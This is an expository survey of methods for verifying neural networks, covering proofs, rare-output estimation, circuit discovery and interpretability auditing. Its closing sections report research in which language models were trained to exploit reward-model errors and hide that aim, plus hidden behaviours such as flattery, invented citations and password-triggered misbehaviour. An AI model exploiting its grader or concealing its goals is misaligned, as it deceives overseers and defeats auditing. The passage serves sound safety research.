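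*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) points out that the theory of debate needs two equally able systems, at least one of which argues for the truth. The theory also depends on lies being harder to tell than to refute. But a dishonest debater may be able to build a long argument with a flaw that is very hard to find. Brown-Cohen and colleagues took up this problem again in 2025.

Chen and colleagues therefore return to a single prover. Another group had proved that no such method can work for every computation that relies on human judgement, because the result may depend on every answer and the verifier would have to check them all. Chen and colleagues avoid this by considering only computations whose result stays the same if a small share of the answers change, so the verifier can check a random sample. If more than 1% of the judgements would have to be false to change the verdict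 on the contract, reading about 300 clauses would give a 95% chance of catching a dishonest prover, by the same arithmetic as the 3/n rule for tests.

Chen and colleagues argue that this condition is natural, because people make mistakes and a result that depends on a few of their answers isn't very meaningful. But a judgment of harmlessness often does depend on a few answers. One disastrous clause in 10,000 can ruin a contract, and a random sample of 300 clauses would miss it 97% of the time. Asking several people about each clause doesn't help, since answers about the bad clause would still be only a ten-thousandth of the total. Debate can handle a single bad clause if the opposing system finds it and has an incentive to point it out.

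The classical theory also assumes that the verifier carries out every check perfectly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) studies what happens when the verifier is a person who makes mistakes. If someone overlooks a decisive failed check one time in 20, a false claim gets through at least 5% of the time, however large the prime. Three people who make independent mistakes would all overlook it only one time in 8,000. But their mistakes may not be independent if they are all listening to the same persuasive AI.

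## Can understanding a network's mechanism make a guarantee affordable?

Interactive proofs let a verifier check a claim with little computation, but the prover's computation may still be impossibly long. Knowing how a network works might shorten the prover's task. If researchers could work out the steps that training has encoded in the network's weights, a proof could follow those steps, as the proof for insertion sort does, instead of checking every input.

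### Finding the largest of four numbers

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this on 151 very small transformers, which they trained from different random starting weights. Each has one layer with a single attention head, reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and should output the largest. On average, the transformers give the right answer for 99.92% of all possible inputs.

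The most direct way to prove a network's accuracy is to run it on all 64^4 sequences, about 16.8 million. This takes roughly 140 trillion arithmetic operations per network. Each extra number in the sequence multiplies the cases by 64, and four was the longest length the researchers could feasibly check this way.

They then worked out what the networks do. The attention head gives each number in the sequence a weight, and raising a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4. A number five larger than another therefore gets nearly 500 times as much attention. The head copies what it attends to into the output, so the network outputs the largest number. The order of the numbers hardly affects the result, nor does a second path that runs directly from the last number to the output.

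The first shorter proof relies on the head adding up a separate contribution from each position. This means, for example, that the network must get the sequence 50, 12, 31, 7 right if it gets certain simpler sequences right, some made only from 50, 12 and 7 and the others only from 50, 31 and 7. A proof therefore needs to consider only the largest number, the last number and one other at a time, which gives fewer than 64^3 (about 262,000) combinations. With some reuse of intermediate results, the whole calculation takes 34 million operations, about four million times fewer than running the network on every sequence.

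This calculation counts as a proof because Gross and colleagues also proved that its result can't exceed the true accuracy of any network of this design. On average, it guarantees an accuracy of at least 95.3%. Nearly all of the other 5% are correct answers that the calculation counts as wrong because it can't confirm them.

### Shorter proofs and weaker guarantees

Even shorter proofs use more of the explanation. The network gives so little attention to numbers far below the largest that a proof can treat them all the same way, assuming each time that the most damaging of them is present. The worst case can also be worked out for each part of the network separately. These simplifications reduce the work to about two million operations but lower the guarantee to 70.2%.

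As with interval bounds, the worst cases for different parts of a network may be unable to occur together, so adding them weakens the guarantee. Suppose one part contributes y and another contributes z − y, where y lies between 0 and 10 and z between −1 and 1. The total is z, so it is never below −1. But the lowest values of the two parts are 0 and −11, which add up to a bound of −11. Moving the −y into the first part before finding the worst cases gives the tight bound of −1. Gross and colleagues used a similar rearrangement, without which their guarantee drops from 70.2% to 34.9%.

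The table gives average results for some of their 102 proof strategies.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Consider at most three different numbers at a time | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group small numbers and separate the parts | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without the trick for shared quantities | 2 million | 34.9% |
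| Simplify the direct path and bound the error crudely | 2 million | 0.0003% |

How much a proof guarantees depends on the quality of the explanation as well as the length of the proof. The description "larger numbers get more attention" fit some of the networks more closely than others, and proofs of the same length tended to guarantee more for the networks it fit better. Gross and colleagues therefore also see their method as a way to measure how well somebody has understood a network.

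The amount of computation saved grows with the length of the input. For sequences of 20 numbers, running every case would take about 10^21 times as much computation as training GPT-3. The proof that handles three numbers at a time finished in under two minutes and guaranteed 88.4%. For sequences of ten numbers, it guaranteed 91.4%.

Testing a few thousand random sequences could give a tighter estimate of average accuracy, but the proof adds certainty about each sequence it confirms. Still, a guarantee of 88.4% is far too weak for a harm that must happen less than once in a million uses, because it allows the network to fail on more than a tenth of its inputs.

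### Why small unexplained errors add up

Every explanation of a network leaves something out, and a proof must allow for the worst possible effect of what is left out. Suppose an explanation omits 10,000 small contributions to the output, each between −0.01 and 0.01. If their signs are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically no more than about 1. In the worst case, they all have the same sign and add up to 100. A proof must allow for 100 unless somebody can show why the contributions cancel.

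Gross and colleagues ran into this problem even in a one-layer network. A single simple pattern, about 620 times as strong as the next one, accounts for almost all of the attention head's behaviour. However, that behaviour comes from multiplying several matrices. When the researchers simplified each matrix separately and assumed the worst about how the errors combined, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up from layer to layer. If so, better interpretability tools alone wouldn't solve the problem.

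Gross and colleagues planned to move on to one-layer networks that also contain ReLUs and do modular addition. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) cites two later papers on compact proofs and presents such proofs mainly as a way to evaluate explanations researchers found by other means. The 2024 results extended the method to longer inputs but not to deeper networks. Gross and colleagues call it an open question whether the method can handle larger models, and think the answer depends largely on whether interpretability can.

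### Assuming independence until there is a reason not to

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that funded Gross and colleagues' work, wants to replace the worst-case assumption with a best guess. Its researchers derive an estimate from the network's weights, treating quantities as independent until they find a reason they aren't. They call this a heuristic argument.

Suppose a network does something dangerous only when 30 particular units all fire at once, and each unit fires on half of all inputs. If the units are independent, they all fire together on one input in 2^30, or about one in a billion. Testers would need around three billion random inputs for a 95% chance of seeing this even once, whereas the heuristic estimate only requires multiplying the 30 probabilities together.

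But suppose all 30 units are also connected to the same trigger, which appears in one input in a million and makes every one of them fire. The dangerous event is then about 1,000 times more common than the estimate. Statistics on the units would barely reveal the trigger, since each unit would still fire about half the time and any two would look almost independent. A million random tests could easily miss it too. Somebody who found the shared connection in the weights could correct the estimate to one in a million. A connection can also make the estimate too high. If one of the units fires only when another is off, the dangerous event never happens.

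A heuristic estimate can be too low without anything in the calculation revealing it, so it is not a sound certificate. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center believe, but have not proved, that whenever such an estimate is badly wrong, the network has some structure that explains the error, and that an algorithm could use a description of this structure to correct the estimate. The Center's *Competing with sampling* explains that this description might be as long as the list of weights, and that the researchers don't expect people to understand it.

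They call an estimate "mechanistic" if it never assumes that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose the structure found so far suggests that a network's average output is 0, and the network then outputs 1 on 100 test inputs. A statistician would estimate an average near 1. A mechanistic estimator would count those 100 inputs as 1 and keep counting the others as 0 until something in the network's structure justified a change. This would prevent a model from earning trust by recognising tests and behaving well in them, though it seems perverse for an ordinary network.

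Finding the structure may be very hard. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* notes that most cryptographers think a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights could be scrambled like this, no efficient analysis of the finished network would reveal its structure. The Center therefore plans to monitor training and record each piece of structure as it forms. A developer could do this, but an outside auditor would need access to the training run as well as the finished weights.

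### Estimating rare outputs of small language models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested several methods for estimating how often a transformer would rank one particular token as the most likely to come next. They used models with one, two and four layers and fed them random text of eight kinds, such as strings of English words or hexadecimal characters.

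They ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs of each kind to measure how often each token was the model's top prediction. They then chose tokens that came top between once in 100,000 inputs and once in a billion, and allowed each method only 65,536 runs of the model. With so few runs, plain random sampling would usually find no input for which a given one of these tokens came top.

Two of the methods use importance sampling, which oversamples inputs that favour the rare output and then reduces their weight to compensate. An input drawn 1,000 times as often as normal counts for a thousandth as much each time. The other two methods extrapolate from the model's internal activity or its output scores. One of these splits the activity just before the output into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent. It can then pair the first part from any run with the second part from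 any other, so 65,536 runs supply up to 4.3 billion artificial cases.

Both kinds of method did better than plain sampling, and importance sampling generally did best. Wu and Hilton are still interested in extrapolation because importance sampling has to find inputs that produce the rare output. If a model misbehaves only after a secret password, that search may fail, and the estimate will then be far too low. Extrapolation doesn't need to find such an input, but an assumption of independence could hide the password just as it hid the trigger for the 30 units.

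*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) approaches the same task by breaking a rare event into a chain of more common ones. Suppose one input in 100 brings the target token fairly close to the top, one in 100 of those brings it closer still, and one in 100 of those puts it first. The overall probability is one in a million, but no stage requires finding anything rarer than one in 100.

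In all these tests, the researchers knew the exact input distribution and the event was a single token. Nobody can write down the distribution of requests to a chatbot, and harm can rarely be reduced to one token.

### Beating random sampling on random networks

After these tests, the Center's team moved to simpler networks, according to the talk *Low probability estimation*. They also adopted a more definite goal, the matching sampling principle. This is the conjecture that every type of network has a mechanistic estimator that, given a suitable description of the network's structure, is at least as accurate as random sampling with the same amount of computation.

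*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for estimating a network's average output without running it on any input. The method is for one type of network, the multilayer perceptron, which is a plain layered network without attention, and the weights are left at random values. It starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates, layer by layer, the approximate distribution of the units' values. For each layer it tracks the averages, how pairs of units vary together, and similar quantities for larger groups of units. The quantities for larger groups measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve.

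For a network with n units in each layer, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to get an error of about ε. Wu and colleagues prove that, when ε is small enough, their method takes time proportional to only n/ε². The proof covers networks of a fixed depth whose units apply polynomial functions. It averages over the random weights, so it doesn't guarantee the estimate for any particular network.

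They also tested ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 units. In some cases their method matched the accuracy of sampling while using less than a hundredth of the arithmetic, but it often took longer to run because they hadn't optimised it for the hardware.

The new method's advantage over sampling is greater for rare events. Sampling N inputs reveals almost nothing about events much rarer than one in N. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that, with a similar amount of arithmetic, the new method sometimes came within 30% of the right probability for events 100 times rarer than that. For example, with the computation needed for a million samples, it might give a useful estimate for an event that happens once in 100 million inputs.

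But these networks don't do anything useful, and the method works because they are random. Each unit adds up many small, unrelated contributions, so its value roughly follows a bell curve, and the departures that matter involve only small groups of units. Training can create a connection among 30 units, like the shared trigger, that hardly affects any pair of them. A method that tracked only small groups would miss it. Even in untrained networks, these methods break down as the networks get deeper, according to AIcrowd, which is running a contest with the Center to improve them.

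The Alignment Research Center compares this result to part of the first step in a proof by induction, with the much harder step to trained networks still to come. In 2025 its researchers reported substantial progress on two-layer networks in which only the second layer is trained, but not a full solution. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* acknowledges that there isn't yet a single fully understood, non-trivial example of describing a network's structure and using it to correct an estimate, and says that "continued failure will be a huge red flag".

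If they succeed, developers could estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and train it to do so less often, without ever seeing a catastrophic output. Developers would still need a program that identifies catastrophic outputs, so they would still face the difficulty of specifying harm.

### Circuits with a proof attached

Researchers can also use existing verifiers to check whether an explanation matches the network. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) does this for circuits. Researchers usually test a circuit on a sample of inputs, replacing the activity outside it with other values, as Wang and colleagues did. The circuit might match the network on all of these inputs but differ on a slightly changed version of one of them.

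Hadad and colleagues instead prove that the outputs of the network and the circuit differ by at most a set amount δ for every input within a small distance of chosen examples. They join the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network that gives both the same input, then use α,β-CROWN to bound the difference between the outputs. They also prove a second kind of guarantee, which keeps the chosen examples fixed and lets the activity outside the circuit take any values that inputs in a given region could produce. This addresses the objection that a circuit may seem to work only because of the replacement values researchers picked.

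Hadad and colleagues' basic algorithm finds a circuit by starting with the whole network and trying to remove one component at a time, leaving it out if the verifier can still prove the match. The result may be larger than necessary. Suppose three components contribute y, x and −x to a total that should equal y. Removing any one of them gives a wrong total, so the algorithm keeps all three, although the first alone is enough. They also give algorithms with stronger guarantees that the circuit is small, but these need more calls to the verifier.

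The paper tests its method on the kind of image classifiers researchers commonly use to evaluate verifiers, which are far smaller than leading language models. It reports that circuits found by sampling stopped matching the network after even tiny changes to the input, while the circuits found by its own method came with proofs that this couldn't happen within the chosen regions.

A proved match could support a safety claim. If the circuit's output provably stays at least 0.2 below some limit throughout a region, and the network's output is always within 0.1 of the circuit's there, then the network also stays below the limit. But to prove the match, the verifier has to analyse the whole network and the circuit together, which is usually at least as hard as checking the limit on the network directly. The method therefore makes an explanation more trustworthy without reducing the work needed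 for the first guarantee. It could save work later if the circuit is much smaller than the network and developers want to prove many properties over the same region.

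## What limits do interpretability's own tools face?

Researchers have to verify their explanations of how a network works. Suppose they conclude that a network sorts lists of ten numbers by insertion sort. If its outputs match those of insertion sort on every list, then the proof that insertion sort gives correct outputs also covers the network. But the requirement that the outputs always match is a specification too, and checking it can be as hard as checking any other.

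Matching a network's outputs would be enough for a claim about harm, but it wouldn't show how the network works, because different algorithms can give the same outputs. For example, merge sort, which sorts each half of a list separately and then combines them, produces the same sorted list as other sorting algorithms. To support a claim about the mechanism, researchers also have to compare what happens inside.

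### Checking that an explanation fits

No algorithm can decide, for every pair of programs, whether the two behave identically. Such an algorithm could tell whether any program always outputs 0 by comparing it with one that does. Rice's theorem rules this out because always outputting 0 is a semantic property.

A trained network with a fixed input size is finite, so this result doesn't apply to it. A closer comparison is with Boolean circuits, which are arrangements of AND, OR and NOT gates with a fixed number of on-off inputs. (These are different from the circuits that interpretability researchers look for.) Deciding whether two Boolean circuits are equivalent is coNP-complete. In a coNP problem, every "no" answer has evidence that a computer can check quickly, in this case an input for which the two circuits give different outputs. No one has found a kind of evidence that would let a computer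 quickly check every "yes" answer.

The proof of hardness uses SAT puzzles again. Any such puzzle can be written as a Boolean circuit that outputs 1 when its inputs solve the puzzle. The puzzle has no solution exactly when this circuit is equivalent to one that always outputs 0.

Chip designers routinely prove that an optimised design behaves like the original, even when there are far too many inputs to try. This is often possible because the two designs share much of their internal structure, so software can match them piece by piece. An explanation of what each part of a network does could similarly help prove how the network behaves, as it did in the compact proofs for small transformers.

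Gödel's theorems matter much less here. For a finite network and a finite explanation, Peano arithmetic can always prove whether the explanation fits the network, because a proof can check every input. The practical obstacles are the work needed to find and check an explanation, the ambiguity when several explanations fit, and poor coverage.

### How hard is it to find a circuit?

Computer scientists studied how hard it is to compute explanations for inputs before they studied the same question for circuits. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) considers, among other things, the smallest part of an input that guarantees a model's decision whatever the rest contains. Suppose a bank approves a loan if 5 × job + 3 × savings + 2 × guarantor is at least 5, where each item is 1 if the applicant has it and 0 if not. For an applicant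 with all three, the job alone guarantees approval, because the score can't fall below 5.

In a model with a single layer of weights, like this one, a computer can quickly find the smallest such reason by adding the most influential items one at a time until the others can no longer change the decision. For networks with hidden layers, Barceló and colleagues proved that the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which most researchers believe is harder than NP-complete. The problem is to decide whether some small set of items keeps the decision the same however the others are filled in. Even a computer that could instantly check any proposed set would still have to search for the right one.

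Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, asked similar questions about the neurons inside a multilayer perceptron. They call a circuit sufficient if it still gives the network's answer after every other neuron is removed. The table shows some of their results. "Fast" means the running time grows only polynomially with the network's size.

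| What researchers want to find | For given inputs | For every possible input |
|---|---|---|
| A small sufficient circuit | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| A small set of neurons whose removal changes the answer | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| A small set of neurons that switches the answer when it receives activity copied from another input | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| A small set of neurons that overlaps every sufficient circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |
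| Neurons that respond to one set of examples and not to another | Fast | Unknown |
| A sufficient circuit with at least one neuron known to matter | Fast | Unknown |

The hard problems in the table stay hard even when an approximate answer is enough. Adolfi and colleagues prove, under standard assumptions, that no fast method can always find a circuit within some fixed number of neurons of the smallest. Nor can a fast method get arbitrarily close to the smallest size in percentage terms. They also rule out three kinds of method that are allowed to fail occasionally.

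The difficulty remains even if the network is shallow or the search is limited to small circuits. There are about 3 × 10^41 ways to choose 20 neurons from 1,000, and the theorems give strong reason to doubt that any method avoids this kind of growth in every case.

The last row of the table describes what Adolfi and colleagues call a quasi-minimal circuit. It gives the network's answer on an input and contains one neuron whose removal would change that answer. If the network's 1,000 neurons were removed one at a time, in any order, the original answer would be lost by the end, unless an empty network also gives it. Some single removal must therefore change the original answer to a different one, and a computer can find such a removal in about ten runs by repeatedly halving the range it searches. The circuit just before that removal is quasi-minimal, though it may still contain hundreds of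 neurons that do nothing useful.

Adolfi and colleagues think this explains the mixed record of existing tools. An automatic method by Conmy and colleagues tests components one at a time and removes those that make little difference. Because the method is fast, it probably can't solve the hard problems, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. These circuits can be useful even when they contain unnecessary parts or fail on new inputs.

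Some checks are also practical once researchers have narrowed their search to a few parts of the network. Suppose they want to know whether removing any combination of 20 particular neurons would change the network's answer to a given request. There are about a million combinations, and a computer can try them all even if the network is large. But researchers still need another way to choose the 20 neurons.

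The hardness results, like those for verification, concern the worst case. Verification is NP-hard, yet α,β-CROWN settled 94% of its competition problems. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that methods developed for SAT might work on the NP-complete versions of the circuit-finding problems. They also accept that trained networks might have some structure that makes circuits easier to find, but they think the experimental evidence so far points against this. Someone who finds a circuit with a fast method usually can't know whether a much smaller one exists.

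Their proofs treat each neuron separately. Transformers contain multilayer perceptrons, so the results are relevant to the search for circuits of individual neurons in language models. Searching among larger parts, such as attention heads, leaves fewer combinations to try, but each part is harder to explain.

### Several explanations for the same network

Even unlimited computing power wouldn't guarantee a single right explanation. Consider a network that should output "yes" when exactly one of two inputs, x and y, is 1. It has four hidden units. A1 and A2 each output x + y, and B1 and B2 each output 1 if both inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. The network adds the outputs of the two A units, subtracts twice the sum of the outputs of the two B units, and outputs "yes" if the result is above 0.5.

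Of the 15 ways to keep at least one of the four units, seven still give the right answer for every input. Four of these circuits pair one A unit with one B unit, and they tie for smallest. Two more combine one A unit with both B units, and the seventh is the whole network.

Each circuit also has more than one description. A1 and B1 might count the inputs that are on and subtract two if both are, or they might equally combine two logical tests, "at least one" and "not both". Both descriptions give the right output for all four combinations of inputs.

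In 2025, Méloux and colleagues trained very small networks on logical functions and listed every candidate explanation of how they worked. In one network, they found dozens of circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and hundreds of ways to interpret a typical circuit as logic gates. They also started from algorithms and looked for them in the network, and found that several algorithms fitted the same network and that a single algorithm could fit in several places.

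This ambiguity matters little if researchers only want to predict the output on inputs they have checked, but it matters more if they want to remove a behaviour. Deleting A1 and B1 from the network above changes none of its answers, because A2 and B2 do the same job. Wang and colleagues found a real example in GPT-2 small, where backup heads took over when the regular ones were missing. Developers who find and delete one circuit for a dangerous behaviour can't assume they have removed the behaviour.

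### Circuits that change with the examples

Researchers usually define a behaviour by a set of examples, and the circuit they find can depend on which examples they choose. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Méloux and colleagues on EAP-IG, a common method for finding circuits in transformers. The method's circuits changed markedly when the researchers reworded the prompts without changing the behaviour studied. Similarly, in image classifiers, a circuit found with photographs of crocodiles on land may work poorly for crocodiles in water.

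As a remedy, Anani and colleagues run any such search many times, each time deleting a random share of the examples. They certify that a component belongs in the circuit if it appears in more than, say, 90% of the results, and that it doesn't belong if it is missing from more than 90%. Otherwise they leave it undecided.

To see why the certificate holds, suppose each run deletes each example with probability 91%, and somebody changes five examples. In 62% of runs (0.91^5), all five are deleted, so the changes make no difference. At worst, the other 38% of runs all switch to voting against the component, and its share of the vote falls from 90% to 52%, which is still a majority. The outcome is therefore the same whichever five examples somebody adds, removes or replaces, although the component might fall short of the 90% needed for a new certificate. The method estimates these shares from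 a limited number of runs, so the guarantee holds only with a chosen level of statistical confidence.

Anani and colleagues tested their method on two kinds of image classifier and on GPT-2 small. Certified circuits were up to 56% more accurate than ordinary ones and had up to 80% fewer components. In the circuit for African crocodiles, the method kept neurons that respond to teeth and left out one that responds to birds, which presumably appeared in some of the photographs.

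The certificate guarantees that a circuit is stable, not that it is correct, so a search that returned the same circuit whatever the examples would pass with a perfect score. The certificate also covers only a few changes at once, and rewording all the prompts in a set of 100 counts as 100 changes. To cover that many at the same 90% threshold, each run would have to delete about 99.5% of the prompts, leaving half a prompt on average. The improvement in accuracy suggests that the method removes some accidental components, but its guarantee doesn't cover the rewording that Méloux and colleagues studied.

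Hadad and colleagues address the different risk that a circuit stops matching the network when the input changes slightly. Even a circuit that passed both checks might be one of several that match the network.

### What sparse autoencoders leave out

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, so a circuit made of neurons can be hard to interpret. Many researchers therefore use sparse autoencoders, which are small extra networks that learn to rewrite a model's activity as a sum of a few entries from a long list. Researchers call these entries features and name each one after the texts that activate it most strongly.

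If x is the list of numbers that describes the model's activity at some point, the autoencoder gives

x = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + e.

Each d is a feature, each f is that feature's strength, and e is the error. Training is meant to make e small while keeping most strengths at zero. For a sentence about bank fraud, the sum might include "finance" at strength 4 and "crime" at strength 2, plus an unlabeled error.

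Researchers can measure how much an autoencoder's error matters by removing the part of the model's activity that the autoencoder failed to capture and running the model on only the features it identified. OpenAI reported in 2024 that GPT-4 then performed about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. In GPT-2 small, removing the error changed the model's predictions 2 to 4.5 times as much as a random change of the same size, so the model was evidently using some of what the autoencoder missed.

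A longer list of features reduces the error but creates other problems. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues tested whether these lists converge on one complete set of basic features. They found that features from a larger autoencoder could add information that a smaller one had missed, but that many features in the longer lists were combinations of other features. A feature for Einstein, for example, broke down into features such as "scientist" and "Germany". The list length a researcher chooses therefore influences which concepts the model appears to use.

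It is hard to judge how good a sparse autoencoder's list of features is, because nobody knows the correct features of a real language model. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) avoids this problem on particular tasks by comparing the autoencoder's features with a second list, made with knowledge of the concepts the task requires. This wouldn't work for an unknown form of deception, since nobody would know which concepts to put on the second list.

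In 2025 Anthropic used related tools to trace how its models turn a prompt into an answer. Its researchers replaced parts of a model with more interpretable components and diagrammed how these influenced one another on a single prompt, with separate entries for whatever the replacements failed to reproduce. They reported that the method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even when it succeeded, it captured only a fraction of what the model was doing, and a prompt of a few dozen words could take a person several hours to analyse.

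The figure of a quarter depends on the researchers' own judgement of what counts as satisfying. It is impressive progress in understanding language models, since a few years earlier researchers could explain almost nothing about models of this size. But a safety guarantee would also have to cover the other three-quarters of prompts, which may include the dangerous ones.

### How could anyone show that nothing was missed?

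Amodei argues that people struggle to rule out dangerous behaviour in AI models because they can't see the mechanisms behind it. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (May 2025), Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, explained why he no longer believes interpretability will solve this. He had shared the hope of many researchers, who reasoned that an AI can easily say reassuring things but would find it harder to fake its internal activity.

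Nanda agrees that outside tests have serious flaws but thinks interpretability's are just as deep. He asks how researchers who search a model for a mechanism that produces deception and find nothing can know they "didn't just miss it." It isn't clear whether they would need to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of the model to rule one out.

Explaining a very high percentage of a model can still leave a lot unexplained. If researchers understood all but 0.1% of GPT-3's 175 billion weights, the remaining 175 million would be more than GPT-2 small has in total. Those weights could easily hold a complicated mechanism, although counting weights is only a rough way to measure how much of a model is understood.

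Nanda expects models to contain some clean, understandable structure along with a long tail of special cases and half-learned rules. He guesses that important abilities such as deception belong to the clean part, but he isn't sure. A very capable model might also develop internal activity that misleads interpretability tools. He presents this as a personal forecast and says a change in how developers train models, or large numbers of AI researchers, could prove him wrong.

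One commenter on the post suggested a way to avoid having to prove that nothing was missed. If researchers understand 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part, so any deceptive mechanism in the other 0.1% would have no effect. The part they run might still be good enough to do useful research or to supervise the full model.

This reply is clever because it replaces a system that nobody can verify with one that might be easier to verify, as Melo and colleagues' filter does. Its weakness is that explanations are far below 99.9%. Another commenter knew of none that accounted for more than 20–50% of even the small part of a model it was meant to explain. Anthropic's largest set of replacement components for a small research model, run without the errors, predicted the same next word-piece as the original only about half the time.

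Nanda answered that running only the understood part of a model might still include things people don't understand. A feature labelled "finance" has an exact strength as well as a name. Later layers may respond differently to strengths of 4.0 and 4.3, even though the explanation for both is just "finance". The feature may also mean something slightly different from its label. In either case, the simplified model would still contain behaviour that nobody had explained.

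Researchers could try to prevent this by replacing each exact strength with the value their explanation predicts. That would test the explanation much more strictly, but the model would probably perform worse. Nanda accepted that a stricter definition of understanding might answer this part of his objection. He would still worry about what could emerge from combining many pieces that each make sense, much as harmless components don't guarantee a harmless whole. But he mainly doubted whether anyone could achieve that level of understanding. If they could, he thought the idea might well help.

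Other commenters questioned whether safety requires such complete understanding. One argued that developers only need to know whether deception is high and rising or low and falling as each generation of AI helps to align the next. Even tools that missed half of all deception in every generation could show the trend. But if the tools worked less well on newer models, deception might appear to fall while it was rising.

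Another commenter said that a probe from Apollo Research had detected strategic deception with 95–99% accuracy. A probe is a simple formula that researchers train to recognise something, such as deception, from a model's internal activity. Nanda replied that he would be shocked if probes could give more than 99% confidence on new generations of models in unfamiliar situations. He thought 99% might be possible for a well-studied model on a well-studied task where researchers already know the right answers.

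Explanations can also go out of date if a model keeps learning after its release. Nanda wasn't very worried about this, because he expected small amounts of further training to leave most of an explanation intact. He added that a company that can afford to train its model continuously can also afford to update its interpretability tools regularly. Any proof based on the explanation would have to be updated too, since a proof covers only one version of a program.

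Nanda later became more definite about the limits. Wiblin, who interviewed him, reports that Nanda considers the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead", and by December 2025 his team had turned to more pragmatic work. He still expects interpretability to be useful as one safeguard among several, particularly if it catches problems that outside tests miss. In the May post, he was more optimistic about using it to show that a model is misaligned than to show that it isn't. Researchers could establish misalignment by finding a single mechanism and confirming it by other means, even if they didn't understand much of the model.

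## How much do incomplete interpretability tools find in real audits?

A tool that explains only a small part of a model may still help auditors find a flaw in the model. Researchers measure how much a tool helps by running auditing games, in which they train a flaw into a model and ask people who don't know what the flaw is to find it.

### A model that plays to its grader

Samuel Marks of Anthropic and colleagues described the best-known game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). The game is based on a common stage of training, in which a language model learns to write answers that score well with a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people will prefer. Reward models make mistakes, and a language model can raise its score by exploiting them instead of giving better answers.

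Marks and colleagues trained a model to do this and to hide it. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, later repeated the work on Llama 3.3 70B, which anyone can download. The model was first trained on invented documents describing 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as preferring answers that end by recommending a film. The researchers then trained it to exploit most of these errors, and finally to conceal its aim when questioned.

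They left five errors out of the second stage to test whether the model had learned separate habits or a general aim. The replicated model exploited these five more often after training on the others, so it seems to have acquired a general aim of getting high scores from the reward model. A model with only separate habits would not be expected to exploit an error it had only read about.

Four human teams investigated the original model, and three of them found its objective. Marks and colleagues had the model write the user's next message instead of its own, and 1.2% of the samples contained clues about the errors. The share was 11.4% when they had it continue a description of an assistant with strange habits. They also found clues inside the network using sparse autoencoders, which break its activity down into features.

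The same two outside methods got almost nothing from the replicated model, presumably because it had learned to conceal its aim more thoroughly. But Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues found an internal feature that became active where the model exploited an error, whether by adding a needless decimal point or recommending a film. The feature also became active on the invented documents. An auditor who noticed this could guess that the odd habits had a common cause. However, the feature also responds to chemistry and other technical subjects. The researchers already knew what they were looking for, and they aren't sure the feature would have helped a team that didn't, because they ran no auditing game.

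The forum post *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession* leaves the same doubt. Its author found 43 features whose activity differed between when a deceptive test model was concealing and when it was confessing. The difference disappeared when the author averaged over whole conversations instead of only the model's replies. An auditor of a new model wouldn't have confessions to compare with.

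### AI auditors

People can play each game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore built AI agents that can play it repeatedly. An agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. It tended to fix on an early guess. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. The researchers found that the interpretability tools and the training data search were both crucial. They had developed the agent on the same game, so it might do worse on others.

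Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) later ran a much broader test, *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests. An investigator agent based on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 chats with each version, sometimes with one extra tool. It then submits ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeds if one is right.

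| Extra tool | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None, only ordinary chat | Black-box | 35.5% |
| A second AI writes varied texts for the model to continue | Black-box | 58.0% |
| A second AI sets up conversations in which the model writes the user's messages | Black-box | 53.2% |
| A second AI writes varied openings for the model's own answers | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | Black-box | 30.9% |
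| Pushing the model's internal activity towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

The benefit of the best three tools came largely from the second AI. When the investigator had to write the prompts itself, it did no better than with ordinary chat.

On average, the five white-box tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by almost 4 percentage points on models with stronger training in concealment. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall but helped with a model that argued against regulating AI. The investigator found that behaviour in one of 16 attempts with chat alone and in eight with a sparse autoencoder, but two of the black-box tools raised this to 15.

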